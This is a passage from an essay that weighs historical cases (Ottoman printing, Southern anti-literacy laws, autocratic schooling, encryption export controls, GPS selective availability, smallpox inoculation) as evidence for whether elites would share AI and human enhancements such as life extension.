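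Coşgel and colleagues reply that demand was low but not zero, and that the industry did well once the government relaxed its rules in the nineteenth century. That is a fair point, but the industry's later success is better evidence of demand in 1831 than in 1500. Müteferrika's slow sales are also inconclusive, because he could not print religious books, which would probably have sold best.

The role of religious scholars is also in dispute. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that they helped to build the new industry. Three judges checked the accuracy of Müteferrika's books, and senior judges revived the press after his death. This undermines the old view that clerics opposed the press, but it is a weaker objection to Coşgel and colleagues' theory, which concerns the scholars' position two centuries earlier. Employing scholars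 as checkers may even have made the press safer for the sultan.

The Ottoman government may also have used printing to raise revenue a generation before it licensed its Muslim subjects to print books. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?*, an article of December 2025, describes tax receipts block-printed in Arabic script in the 1690s. Either the treasury ordered them during a tax reform or forgers made them.

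The Ottoman case is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate suppression than its fame suggests. Sultans probably restricted Arabic type in some way, but nobody has shown that they did so to protect their power, or that many more people would have read books without the restrictions.

### Laws against teaching enslaved people to read

Slaveholders in the American South wrote their reasons for withholding literacy into law. North Carolina's legislature banned teaching slaves to read or write in 1818 and tightened the ban in 1830. According to the opening of the later act, reproduced in NCpedia's *A Bill to Prevent All Persons from Teaching Slaves to Read*, such teaching "has a tendency to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and leads to rebellion. An enslaved person who taught another could receive 39 lashes, according to the text in NC Anchor's *An Act to Prevent all Persons from Teaching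 Slaves to Read*. But the act exempted "the use of figures", presumably because a worker who could count and measure was worth more to his owner, and arithmetic could not be used to spread calls to revolt.

The legislators were particularly worried about the *Appeal*, a pamphlet calling for uprisings to end slavery, which David Walker, a Black abolitionist in New England, distributed in 1829 and 1830. Black sailors carried it south sewn into the seams of clothes, according to Coleman's article for History.com. In December 1829, Georgia's legislature made spreading such writings punishable by death and set a $500 fine, plus imprisonment, for any white person who taught a Black person to read, according to the Zinn Education Project. Owners also worried that enslaved people who learned to write could forge the passes they needed to travel.

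These laws mostly came before the revolt that Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher who could read, led in Virginia in August 1831, though people often treat them as a reaction to it. Georgia and North Carolina had already acted, and Virginia passed its own ban a few months before the revolt. Afterwards, Virginia's legislature debated at length and then further restricted how Black people, free or enslaved, could meet and communicate. The revolt seemed to confirm slaveholders' fears about literacy, but it also showed that a ban on teaching could not keep them safe.

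The census did not record whether enslaved people could read. The best-known estimates for 1860, both rough, come from the historians W. E. B. Du Bois and Carter G. Woodson. Du Bois suggested that about 5% could read, and Woodson suggested about 10% of adults. Some enslaved people learned in secret, but the laws, a lack of free time and the near absence of schools kept literacy low. According to census figures, illiteracy among Black Americans fell from about 80% in 1870 to about 45% in 1900, which shows how much slavery had held literacy back.

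The bans ended because the slaveholders lost a war. In the three decades before that, no commercial pressure or rival supplier had persuaded them to relent. They had little to gain from literate workers, since they took what their workers produced by force and mostly wanted field labour. They also could not reverse a mistake, because a person who has learned to read can't be made to forget it and can teach others. The intelligence treatment would also be irreversible, and an elite that lived by coercion would have the same reason to refuse to share it.

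### Schools built by autocrats

*The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) finds that, on average, democratisation had little or no effect on primary school enrolment. Paglayan used data from 109 countries over 200 years. She compared the change in enrolment in countries that became democracies with the change over the same years in countries that did not, and also checked whether each country's own trend changed after it democratised. Both methods gave the same result. This is evidence against the idea that rulers in general feared educated subjects, because most of them would then have waited to build schools until voters forced them to.

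Timing explains most of this. In an earlier version of the paper, Paglayan (2020) reports that state-controlled primary schooling began about a century before democratisation. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most people already had access to a primary school. Democracy did expand schooling where most people had lacked it, as expected if politicians seek the typical voter's support. But once the typical voter's children are in school, those still left out belong to a minority with few votes, so politicians in a new democracy have less reason to extend schooling to them quickly.

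Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, lists several reasons an autocrat might fund schools, including loyalty, nation-building and a workforce for industry, but argues for another. When mass violence frightens an elite, it may conclude that neither repression nor concessions will keep order for long, and turn to schools that teach children to obey. Her main example is Chile, where the government expanded primary schooling in rebel provinces after a civil war in 1859. It would be odd to reward provinces that had just rebelled, though a nervous government might also have been trying to placate them.

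The enrolment data show that autocrats built schools more clearly than they show why. They also don't measure quality, since a country can enrol every child and still teach them little. But Paglayan's findings seriously weaken any simple claim that elites keep abilities from the people they rule. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that a ruler might leave his subjects uneducated because education helps them organise. Many rulers evidently thought they could get the benefits of education and reduce that danger by controlling what schools taught.

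They may have been wrong in the long run, since a child who learns to read from a textbook that praises the government can later read a newspaper that criticizes it. A ruler who shared personal AI would have more lasting control than a nineteenth-century education minister, because he could keep adjusting what it told people for as long as they used it. The intelligence treatment would not give him that control unless he attached something to it, such as compulsory lessons.

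### Strong encryption for Americans, weaker encryption for foreigners

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, largely controlled American cryptography and kept the best methods classified, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Once universities and companies began to develop their own methods, the government could no longer keep the field to itself, so it used export law instead. Until December 1996 the State Department classed encryption as a munition. The rules covered technical information as well as products, according to MIT's *Export controls*, so even posting a program on the internet could be illegal if people abroad could download it. Americans could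 still use encryption of any strength at home.

The government allowed foreigners some encryption but restricted it by key length. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and every extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has 2^72 times as many. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. A spy agency could presumably do better, but no one had a realistic chance of finding a 128-bit key the same way.

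The United States loosened its export rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In his memorandum, Clinton (1996) cited the spread of encryption for ordinary privacy and its importance to American business. The new rules allowed exports of any strength if the product included key recovery, a spare key that would let the authorities read the messages. For two years, companies could also export weaker 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it.

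Few of these conditions survived for long. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government freed 56-bit products for export in 1998 and backed away from its demands for key recovery. In September 1999 the government announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The final rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), opened exports to individuals, companies and other non-government users. Foreign governments could buy only retail products on the same terms.

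Commercial pressure seems to have done the most to end the controls. American software companies wanted to sell abroad, and critics argued that the controls harmed the national interest by denying strong American products to legitimate users worldwide. Programmers also found ways around the rules. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which the rules allowed people to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his own encryption code, challenged the rules in court.

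The effect of foreign competition is harder to assess. In its report for 2000, the Department of Commerce said that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption products. A year later it said that the number was growing, though mostly among friendly countries. Both times it maintained that controls could be very effective. Officials never conceded that competition had made the policy pointless, but government departments rarely say that about their own policies.

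### A satellite signal with deliberate errors

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of American military satellites that lets a receiver work out its position. From 25 March 1990 the military added errors to the public signal, a practice it called selective availability. Authorised users could remove the errors with a code. According to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, everyone else got a position accurate to about 100 metres 95% of the time. The aim was to stop an enemy using the system's full accuracy against the United States (Aviation Today, *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off*, 2000).

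The deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal first caused problems for the American army. The military switched them off in September 1990, while preparing for the Gulf War, because it was short of military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones. It switched them back on in July 1991.

Civilians found their own way to correct the errors. A station at a precisely known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference, so that nearby receivers can correct for it. The US government was itself expanding a network of these stations, so it was spending money both to create the errors and to correct them. The official question-and-answer page *Selective Availability* told users of this correction service to expect little change when the errors stopped.

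In 1996 Clinton said he would end the degradation of civilian GPS signals by 2006, and he ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, he promised civilians positions up to ten times more accurate. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave the expected accuracy as 12 metres 95% of the time and 6 metres half the time. *Data From the First Week* reports that at a monitoring station in Erlanger, Kentucky, the radius containing 95% of readings fell from 45.0 metres to 6.3, a sevenfold improvement. The earlier radius was already smaller than the official 100 metres.

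Observers disagreed about why Clinton stopped adding errors to GPS signals six years early. Aviation Today reported several theories, including that he wanted to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. Via Satellite pointed to the benefits for the GPS industry and to foreign confidence in the American system. Confidence mattered because European governments were planning their own satellite network, Galileo, and its cost was easier to justify while Washington was deliberately making GPS less accurate. The military had also developed a replacement for the errors, according to This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective*. It could now deny GPS to enemies in a chosen area without affecting the rest of the world.

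So the government gave up a crude form of control once it had a more precise one. In 2007 it decided to buy new satellites that could not degrade the public signal. This made the promise more credible, because a later president could not switch the errors back on once those satellites had replaced the old ones.

### When elites refuse and when they ration

Southern legislators refused to let enslaved people learn to read. Autocrats who built schools shared education in a form they expected to serve them, and the US government offered weaker encryption and a less accurate GPS signal. The Ottoman sultans, as far as anyone can tell, combined refusal with limited sharing. One likely reason for the difference is how easily those in control could separate the useful part of a technology from the part they feared. Washington could easily shorten an encryption key or add noise to a signal, and an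 education minister could choose the textbooks. A slaveholder could allow arithmetic, but he could not teach someone to read only harmless things.

Personal AI is exceptionally easy to divide this way, because a developer can offer the public a less capable model and keep the best one for itself (see *Why AI developers release or hold back their strongest models*). This evidence suggests that elites would be more likely to ration AI than to withhold it entirely. The intelligence treatment is harder to divide, though an elite might offer everyone a mild version and keep the full one for itself. Everyone else would then be better off than before but would still fall further behind the elite.

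The restrictions also lasted longer when people had no alternative supplier. The GPS errors lasted ten years, during which users could buy corrections, and the encryption controls weakened within a decade of free programs reaching the internet. Enslaved people had no other lawful way to get an education, and the bans on teaching them lasted until the Civil War. These are only a few cases, and the elites differed in many other ways, above all in how much they stood to lose. But if competition usually weakens restrictions, a single owner of superintelligence could maintain them for much longer than the US government maintained its encryption controls.

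### The cases nobody remembers

These cases can't show how often elites withhold useful technologies, because they leave out any suppression so successful that it left no trace. As a hypothetical example, suppose elites suppress 50 of 100 useful technologies, and 45 of those suppressions leave no trace. A historian would find 50 shared technologies and 5 suppressed ones, and would conclude that elites suppress only about 9%.

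There is also a bias the other way, towards stories of dramatic bans. One unsupported line by Thevet became a standard fact of Ottoman history. Blair explains that many people wanted to repeat it because it let Europeans feel superior and gave nineteenth-century reformers in the Middle East a warning about too much religious influence. Governments that simply built schools affected far more people, but their story is less exciting.

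It is hard to say which bias is stronger. The record is probably thinnest for technologies that states hold in peacetime. By 1973 mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The agency kept this secret until 1997, when disclosure did it little harm because American academics had found the same idea independently and published it in 1976. If they had not, GCHQ might still be keeping the secret, and the case would be missing from the record.

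## Enhancements that help everyone and enhancements that only help you win

The sultans and slaveholders in the historical cases worried about what other people would do with new abilities. An owner who fears no one might still keep an enhancement to himself because it is worth more to him while nobody else has it.

A *positional good* is something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. A runner who takes a drug that makes her 3% faster may win a race she would have lost, but if every runner takes it, they all pay for the drug and finish in the same order as before. A *spillover* is a benefit to other people from one person's improvement. *Biomedical Enhancements*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a surgeon who takes beta blockers to steady her hands. Her patients gain at least as much as she does.

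Most enhancements are partly positional and also have spillovers. A rough test of how positional an enhancement is for someone is whether they would still want it if everyone else got it too.

The ageing drug passes this test easily. Forty extra healthy years are worth about as much to someone if his neighbours get them too, and perhaps more, since his friends would still be alive. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, agrees that a longer healthy life is good in itself, but he also finds that its value is partly positional. People who expect to die at 110 would resent those who expect to reach 150, and those who live longer could finish projects that the others have no time for.

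The intelligence treatment is valuable partly because it helps people win jobs, arguments and elections, and that benefit disappears if their rivals take it too. They would still understand more and make fewer mistakes. For personal AI, the effect of sharing depends on the task. An AI that diagnoses its user's illness is just as useful when everyone has one, but an AI that trades shares loses its advantage once other traders have it.

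Power is positional, so elites probably value exclusive access more than most people do. A physicist who takes the intelligence treatment would like her colleagues to take it too, because they could then help with her work, while a politician who takes it has less reason to want the opposition to have it.

### Buchanan's comparison with literacy

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks writers on enhancement have focused too much on competition. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that he rejects the assumption that the main benefits go to the enhanced people or their parents. That assumption rests partly on the idea that one person gains only by beating another. Buchanan argues that many enhancements would raise productivity, which he defines broadly as "how good we are at using existing resources to create things we value". He groups them with education,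 farming techniques and legal institutions, which people have used for thousands of years to improve their abilities.

Buchanan's clearest example is literacy. In an interview quoted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he says the only literate person on Earth would have some advantages, but would live in a much poorer world than one where billions can read. Computers are similar, since much of their usefulness comes from hundreds of millions of other people having them.

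Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, lists benefits that Buchanan expects enhancement to bring to people who remain unenhanced, including lower prices, faster scientific progress and help with global threats such as pandemics. If Buchanan is right, states have a reason to spread enhancements and not merely to allow them. Jefferson and colleagues make the economic argument that someone deciding whether to enhance himself may count only his own benefit, so too few people will do it unless the state lowers the price. Douglas notes that governments made primary schooling compulsory partly because they believed it raised productivity, though he mentions this as a warning that they might make enhancement compulsory too.

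The comparison with literacy is a good reason to expect a government that depends on the work of free people to share enhancements, but a much weaker reason to expect this of an elite that relies on coercion, as the slaveholders did.

Buchanan also doesn't expect every enhancement to spread as literacy did. In *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, he told Andersen (2012) that brain implants and genetically engineering embryos would presumably be too expensive for many people and might cause serious inequality. To spread useful inventions faster, he has proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* describes as a treaty body modelled on the World Trade Organization.

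One critic, who accepts that enhancement should be judged as a form of economic development, calls Buchanan's proposal politically conservative. The proposal relies on intellectual property rights, government help for the poor, and an international body that passes technology from the West to poorer countries, much like the market-led development policies of recent decades. This is a serious complaint about justice, because the plan would give people products but leave control of the technology roughly where it was. However, the conservatism makes the proposal more plausible as a prediction of what elites might agree to, since owners are more likely to accept a scheme that lets them keep their ownership.

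### Cleverer citizens

Jefferson and colleagues add that people who learn more easily might become better citizens, who understand difficult policies and work with those they disagree with. They give three reasons why enhancing political leaders alone would not be enough. Society would still need ordinary citizens who trust and cooperate with one another. Voters would have to be able to notice when a much cleverer leader became corrupt. They might also refuse to elect such a leader, since there is some evidence, from a 1969 handbook, that people are put off by candidates more than about 20 IQ points above them. That evidence is thin, but if it is right, politicians who kept the intelligence treatment to themselves could find it harder to win elections. An unelected ruler would not have this problem, and might withhold the treatment because it would help citizens spot corruption.

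Jefferson and colleagues use a thought experiment to answer the worry that elites might take the enhancements and use them to manipulate everyone else. Suppose every group in society became better informed about politics. If the benefits were purely competitive, nobody would end up better off, because every group's opponents would have improved equally. Jefferson and colleagues find that implausible, since a better-informed public would presumably run the country better. So some of the benefits must spill over to others. One group's improvement may help groups whose interests overlap with its own, for instance when it campaigns for sounder economic policy.

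The thought experiment shows that political skill benefits people besides those who have it, but it doesn't show that these benefits outweigh the harm when only one group has the skill. An enhanced elite might manage the economy very well and still make sure it could never be voted out.

### When the first holder gains by sharing

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, puts spillovers and exclusiveness on one scale. Suppose that one person holds an enhancement and could share it with k others. Each of them would then bring him a benefit of s, but he would lose p, the value of being the only one who has it. He gains by sharing when

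k·s > p.

With k = 1,000, s = 2 and p = 1,500, he gains 2,000 from sharing and loses 1,500, so he shares and is 500 better off. If s fell below 1.5, he would keep the enhancement to himself. Buchanan in effect argues that s is larger than most people think. A ruler who fears abler subjects has a larger p. If AI did most useful work, s could fall close to zero (see *Whether elites would still need the population*).

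The rule compares sharing with everyone to sharing with no one, but the holder can also share the enhancement with only some people. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* reports suggestions that society would gain from enhancing particular groups, such as judges, surgeons and pilots. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people are specialists who would each bring the holder 6, while the other 800 would each bring him 1, so the average is still 2. Suppose also that he would lose only a fifth of the value of exclusiveness by sharing with the specialists alone.

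| Who else gets it | Benefit to the holder | Exclusiveness lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 200 specialists | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
| All 1,000 people | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |

The owner does better by sharing with everyone than with nobody, but he does best by sharing only with the specialists. So even when k·s > p, a self-interested owner may leave most people out. He has the most reason to do this when a few people produce most of the spillovers, as in science, and the least when the benefit depends on nearly everyone taking part, as with literacy.

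The holder also ignores what the enhancement is worth to the people who receive it. If s were only 1, he would refuse to share with the 1,000, even if each of them valued the enhancement at 5, for a total gain of 5,000. But if each paid him 1, his benefit from sharing would rise to 2,000 and he would share. Unlike the pension that nobody could credibly promise to a deposed ruler, this payment can be made in advance. Selling is therefore the most obvious way for an enhancement to spread when its owner mainly wants money. It works less well when exclusive access protects his power, because he may refuse any price his subjects can afford.

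A less calculating reason to share the intelligence treatment is that the elite might want more company. Sparrow borrows Buchanan's example of the card game bridge, which adults can't enjoy if one of the players is a small child, to show why enhanced people might exclude everybody else. But people who love bridge also teach it to their friends. Each member of an elite of 50 extraordinarily intelligent people would have only 49 others to talk to.

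### Sparrow's "enhanced rat race"

Sparrow thinks that even widely shared enhancements could make life worse. He imagines them improving as quickly as consumer electronics, so that the best available looks clunky within five years and embarrassing within ten. People could not replace some enhancements the way they replace a phone. Parents can select an embryo only once for each child. A brain implant might work only if surgeons fit it in early childhood, and removing it later could damage tissue that a newer model needs.

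Each group of young people would then have the best abilities for a few years and spend the following decades falling behind younger people. Sparrow suggests that the 20 or 30 years people now spend near their peak, relative to others, could shrink to two or three in their early twenties. This would happen even to people who wanted the enhancement for its own sake rather than to compete. Each person would still have good reason to take it, because refusing would leave them further behind. But most people might prefer that nobody could have it, and Sparrow concludes that governments could be justified in banning some enhancements. Giving everyone free enhancements would not solve the problem unless the state replaced them with newer ones every few years.

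He recognises that newer generations might create enough wealth or knowledge to leave the older ones better off overall, but he doubts this would make up for the feeling of being left behind. He adds that people with different generations of an enhancement may not benefit much from each other's enhancements, which would reduce the spillovers Buchanan expects.

The intelligence treatment fits Sparrow's argument best of the three examples, because people take it once and can't undo it. Someone on the ageing drug could probably switch to a better one, and a developer can update personal AI for all its users overnight. Sparrow also limits his argument to progress that is fast but not explosive. In a world with superintelligence, the difference between two generations of enhanced humans might matter less, since AI would far exceed both.

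The rat race is a problem for an elite, though, because those who take the intelligence treatment first get the worst version. If they later let the public have a much better one, their subjects will outclass them, and they can't catch up by taking the treatment again. They might share only old versions, or stop paying for research into new ones. An elite might do better to wait before taking the treatment, but each member would worry that another had already taken it.

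Positional value can also push a democratic state towards sharing. *Biomedical Enhancements* imagines a pill that improves thinking so much that those who take it always get the best schools and careers. It argues that if only the rich could afford the pill, equality of opportunity would disappear and liberal democracy might not survive. The state might have to subsidise the pill even if this only returned everyone to their old relative positions. That sounds wasteful, but it may be better than letting the rich take all the best schools and careers.

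### When the rich live twice as long

Life extension is the least positional of the three examples, but withholding it could do unusual political damage. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, imagines therapies that raise life expectancy from 80 to 160 and go mainly to the rich. He argues that rich and poor now live very different lives, but with a similar outline. Both turn 30 and 50, choose work and partners, and know roughly how long they have left. This helps them see each other as the same kind of creature. A fiftieth birthday would mean something quite different to a person who expected to live another 110 years.

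Blake worries that the rich would then find it easier to regard the poor as biologically inferior and to ignore their interests. He cites research suggesting that wealthy people already tend to attribute poverty to the failings of poor people. Douglas similarly suggests that enhancement in general might make the enhanced so different that they no longer sympathise with anyone else.

Nobody has been able to test this, and the effect could be small, since many people care deeply about pets, which live for about 15 years. Blake does not think his argument settles whether to develop the therapies. His argument matters here because goodwill is one of the main reasons to expect sharing. If long delays weaken goodwill, an elite that plans to wait until it feels safe before sharing the ageing drug may no longer want to share it by then.

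### Rulers who don't die of old age

A government that needs workers has a strong reason to share the ageing drug. A surgeon who finishes training at 32 and retires at 65 works for 33 years. If she stayed healthy enough to work until 130, she would work for 98 years on the same training, almost three times as long, and pay taxes throughout. The state would also spend less on pensions and on the diseases of old age, if people agreed to retire later. On this argument, s is large and p is small.

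The opposing argument is that death has often removed rulers whom nobody had managed to remove by other means. Joseph Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners from Soviet labour camps within weeks of his death in 1953. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years until his death in 1975, and the country held free elections in 1977. Death forces every ruler to hand over to somebody, though this doesn't always bring change. North Korea has twice passed from father to son with its system intact.

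An ageing drug would weaken this limit only slightly for a ruler who is easy to remove in other ways, but a great deal for a secure one. Suppose that a ruler who never ages has a 5% chance of losing power each year, through a coup, an election or an accident. His chance of lasting 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI-run security cut the yearly risk to 1%, his chance would rise to about 61%. Life extension combined with AI is therefore more worrying than either alone.

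This argument is mainly about whether rulers get the drug, not whether they share it. A dictator can take it whether or not he shares it, so denying it to the public would not protect anyone from him. It might even help him, because he could outlive his opponents. He could also use the drug to reward loyalty, and people who depended on him for another 50 years of life would be reluctant to rebel.

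But keeping the drug from his closest deputies would be dangerous. Ambitious people can tolerate an old leader because they expect their turn to come. Under a leader who never ages, their turn comes only if they remove him. If he also refused them the drug, they would be fighting for their lives as well as his job. He would probably share it with them, but he would still have to worry about their impatience.

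Democracies can separate the two effects with term limits, which would stop a president from ruling for a century while still letting her work in another profession for that long. But most company founders, newspaper owners and large shareholders have no term limits, and longer lives would give them much more time to accumulate wealth and influence. A country that shared the ageing drug with everyone might therefore still need new rules about how long anyone can hold power.

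### Enhancements on sale and in development

By late 2026, most enhancements that people could buy were modest. Doctors in the United States can prescribe modafinil, an alertness drug approved for sleep disorders, to healthy people who want to concentrate. Would-be parents can use genetic tests to decide which embryo to implant, and *Biomedical Enhancements* predicts that testing for traits other than disease will become more common. It also notes that health insurance does not cover enhancements, so buyers have to pay out of pocket.

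The more ambitious longevity therapies were only beginning human trials, so they had no market price. In April 2026 a man in his early seventies became the first person to receive ER-100, a treatment designed to return old cells to a younger state. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the trial, in which 12 people with glaucoma, an eye disease, will each have one injection. The trial may last up to five years and tests only whether the treatment is safe. David Sinclair, the Harvard biologist who helped invent ER-100, hopes it will be a first step towards reversing ageing throughout the body.

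Technology billionaires have paid for much of this research. Google's co-founder Larry Page funded Calico in 2013. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, some of it reportedly from Jeff Bezos. NewLimit, co-founded by Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, raised $435 million for a therapy that aims to rejuvenate liver cells, and expects its first human trial in 2027, according to Cure (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk has called ageing a "very solvable problem".

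Among the heads of the leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI has made some of the largest personal investments in enhancement. He put $180 million into launching Retro Biosciences (Marcus, *Longevity Treatments for a 91-Year-Old?*), and Fortune (2025) reported that he would also contribute to a planned $1 billion round. Retro wants to add ten healthy years to human life. By May 2026, investors valued it at $1.8 billion, and it was running its first trial, of a pill for people with Alzheimer's disease (STAT, *Longevity startup Retro Biosciences says latest fundraising values it at $1.8 billion*). Retro also has a partnership with OpenAI (Contrary Research), so Altman has a personal stake in a company that OpenAI is helping.

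Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing a brain–computer interface, a device that lets people control a computer with their thoughts. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it had invested in Merge. TechInformed reported that the funding round raised about $250 million and valued the company at about $850 million. That made Merge the second-best-funded such venture in the United States, after Musk's Neuralink, but it was still doing early research and had no product to sell (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*).

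The companies' public aims are generous but vague about access. Retro talks about reducing "human misery", and OpenAI described brain–computer interfaces as giving people "a more direct way to express intent". When OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a drug-development platform, in October 2026, it said it wanted treatments to "reach patients sooner". None of these aims commits a company to charging an affordable price or supplying everyone.

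How companies are developing these drugs may matter more than what they say. ER-100, Retro's pill and NewLimit's therapy all target a disease first, so patients will receive them before billionaires who want to enhance themselves. Altman would also make far more money by selling a drug to millions of people than by keeping it for himself and his friends. It is harder to predict whether healthy people could get an approved drug to slow their aging. Doctors could often prescribe it, but if insurers treated that use as an enhancement, only people who could pay the full price would get it.

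Much of the value of a brain–computer interface may come from the AI it connects to. OpenAI plans to work with Merge on AI models for these interfaces. A user could therefore own the hardware and still depend on an AI company for most of what it does.

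## Vaccines and medicines: how life-lengthening technologies reached other people

*SENSible Question*, an article on the website Lifespan.io, argues that billionaires who invest in longevity drugs will not keep them for themselves, because limiting sales would "ruin their investment". Many people believe more broadly that new technologies always start out expensive, then become cheap and spread. Medicine is a good test of this belief because rich people and rich countries have usually been the first to benefit from new ways of staying alive.

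### The lifespans of dukes

Before about 1750, the families of British dukes lived no longer than other people in England, and sometimes died sooner. Over the next century their life expectancy at birth grew, and by 1850–74 it was about 20 years higher than the general population's. The general population's life expectancy began its own lasting rise only then. Overcoming Bias' *Historical Heresy* quotes this comparison from the economist Angus Deaton, who thinks the rich could not buy longer lives until the 1750s, when medicine began to work.

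Other people caught up with the aristocracy slowly. *Medics, Monarchs and Mortality, 1600-1800* (Johansson, 2010) notes that aristocratic women born in 1875–99 could expect to live 66.7 years, a level the average woman in England and Wales reached about 50 years later. *The Legacy of Longevity* (Rahal, Reeves and Tropf, 2020) studied 127,523 descendants of the British aristocracy and found that their lifespans began to rise about 100 years before everyone else's. The gap closed around the time of the 1946 act that created the National Health Service, but has begun to reopen since the 1980s.

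These figures measure life expectancy at birth, which depends heavily on how many small children die. Suppose that 40% of children die at about age 1 and the rest live to 55. The average lifespan is then about 33 years. If the share who die early falls to 20%, the average rises to about 44, although no adult lives any longer.

Kendall, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Health inequality in Britain before 1750*, argue that a change in infant feeding helped the children of dukes survive. Aristocratic mothers used to hand their babies to wet nurses and become pregnant again almost every year, which was bad for the children. Around 1750 a physician, William Cadogan, made breastfeeding fashionable among the rich, and deaths among their small children fell sharply. Poor mothers were already breastfeeding because they had no choice. So part of the elite's gain probably came from giving up a harmful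 habit, and nobody could have withheld that gain from the poor.

Kendall and colleagues also found that in almost every period before 1750, ducal children aged 5 to 14 were already less likely to die than other children. This advantage did not grow afterwards, as it should have if the rich had effective new medicines to themselves. Johansson gives medicine more credit, noting that men in the royal family began to live longer in the seventeenth century. But her figures cover only 49 men and 52 women over three centuries. According to *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England*, adult male aristocrats in general did not overtake the national average until the mid-nineteenth century.

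The early equality between dukes and commoners is also misleading because, as Johansson explains, the rich spent much of the year in crowded, disease-ridden cities, while most poor people lived in the healthier countryside. Within a single city, the rich lived much longer than the poor. Lahelma (2026), in *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world*, reports that in early seventeenth-century Geneva, life expectancy was 37 years for women in the top class and 21 for women in the lowest.

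The 20-year gap depends on who is counted. Johansson cites an estimate that the lead of the aristocracy as a whole was only 8 years in 1838–54 and already shrinking. The safest conclusion is that British elites gained first and other people followed within 50 to 100 years, but the data can't show whether anyone withheld medicine.

An elite can also gain an advantage from things that are open to everyone. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) followed 57,561 politicians in 11 rich countries. Around 1900, most of them died at about the same rate as other people of their age and sex. After 1950 they lived longer than the general population, and the widest gap in life expectancy at age 45 ranged from 4.4 years in the Netherlands to 7.8 in the United States. Clarke and colleagues suggest that politicians may have given up smoking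 sooner and started taking blood-pressure drugs earlier.

### Smallpox

Smallpox inoculation is a clearer case, because the records show who received it and what it cost. A doctor infected a healthy person with matter from a smallpox patient's sores, which usually caused a mild illness and then lasting immunity. Smallpox killed between a seventh and a quarter of the people who caught it naturally, according to *The decline of adult smallpox in eighteenth-century London*. In an early British count, inoculation killed about 1 in 91 of the people who received it.

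In 1721 the king approved a trial of smallpox inoculation on about six condemned prisoners. All of them survived, and royal children were soon being inoculated routinely. Few other people were. Krylova and Earn (2020), in *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*, estimate that 857 people were inoculated in Britain between 1721 and 1727. Johansson blames the slow spread that followed on the physicians who controlled inoculation. They added at least a month of medical supervision and charged up to 25 guineas, about two years' pay for a farm labourer. Then the Suttons, a family of surgeons, simplified the method and cut the price to pennies.

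Contagion gave people a selfish reason to share inoculation. *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities* (Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz, 2015) explains that an inoculated person could infect others, so inoculating only part of a village endangered the rest. Parishes therefore often paid to inoculate everyone at once. This could also save money, because local taxpayers had to pay for nursing and burying poor victims. Neither reason applied well in a big city, where nobody could inoculate the whole population at once and smallpox was always present. Davenport and colleagues found no sign that inoculation reduced smallpox deaths among young children in London or Manchester before 1800.

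Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1796 was safer and cheaper than inoculation with smallpox, and because it used cowpox, a vaccinated person could not give anyone smallpox. Governments and doctors soon tried to vaccinate everyone. In 1803 Spain sent an expedition to vaccinate people in its American colonies. *Medical and Physical Intelligence* records that doctors in Norwich proposed a general vaccination in 1805 to wipe out the disease. England and Wales made vaccination free in 1840 and compulsory for infants in 1853. The World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967, and the last naturally spread case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Rich countries also gained, since they could stop vaccinating their own people.

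Nobody has a sound estimate of how many people died because inoculation stayed expensive for 40 years. Physicians kept the price high to protect their fees, and there is little sign that anyone feared healthier labourers would be harder to rule. Some elites went without inoculation themselves. The French medical establishment had forbidden it, and King Louis XV died of smallpox in 1774.

### HIV drugs

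In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with several drugs at once, which turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year. In 2000 the treatment still cost at least $10,000 per person a year, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where hardly anyone could pay that.

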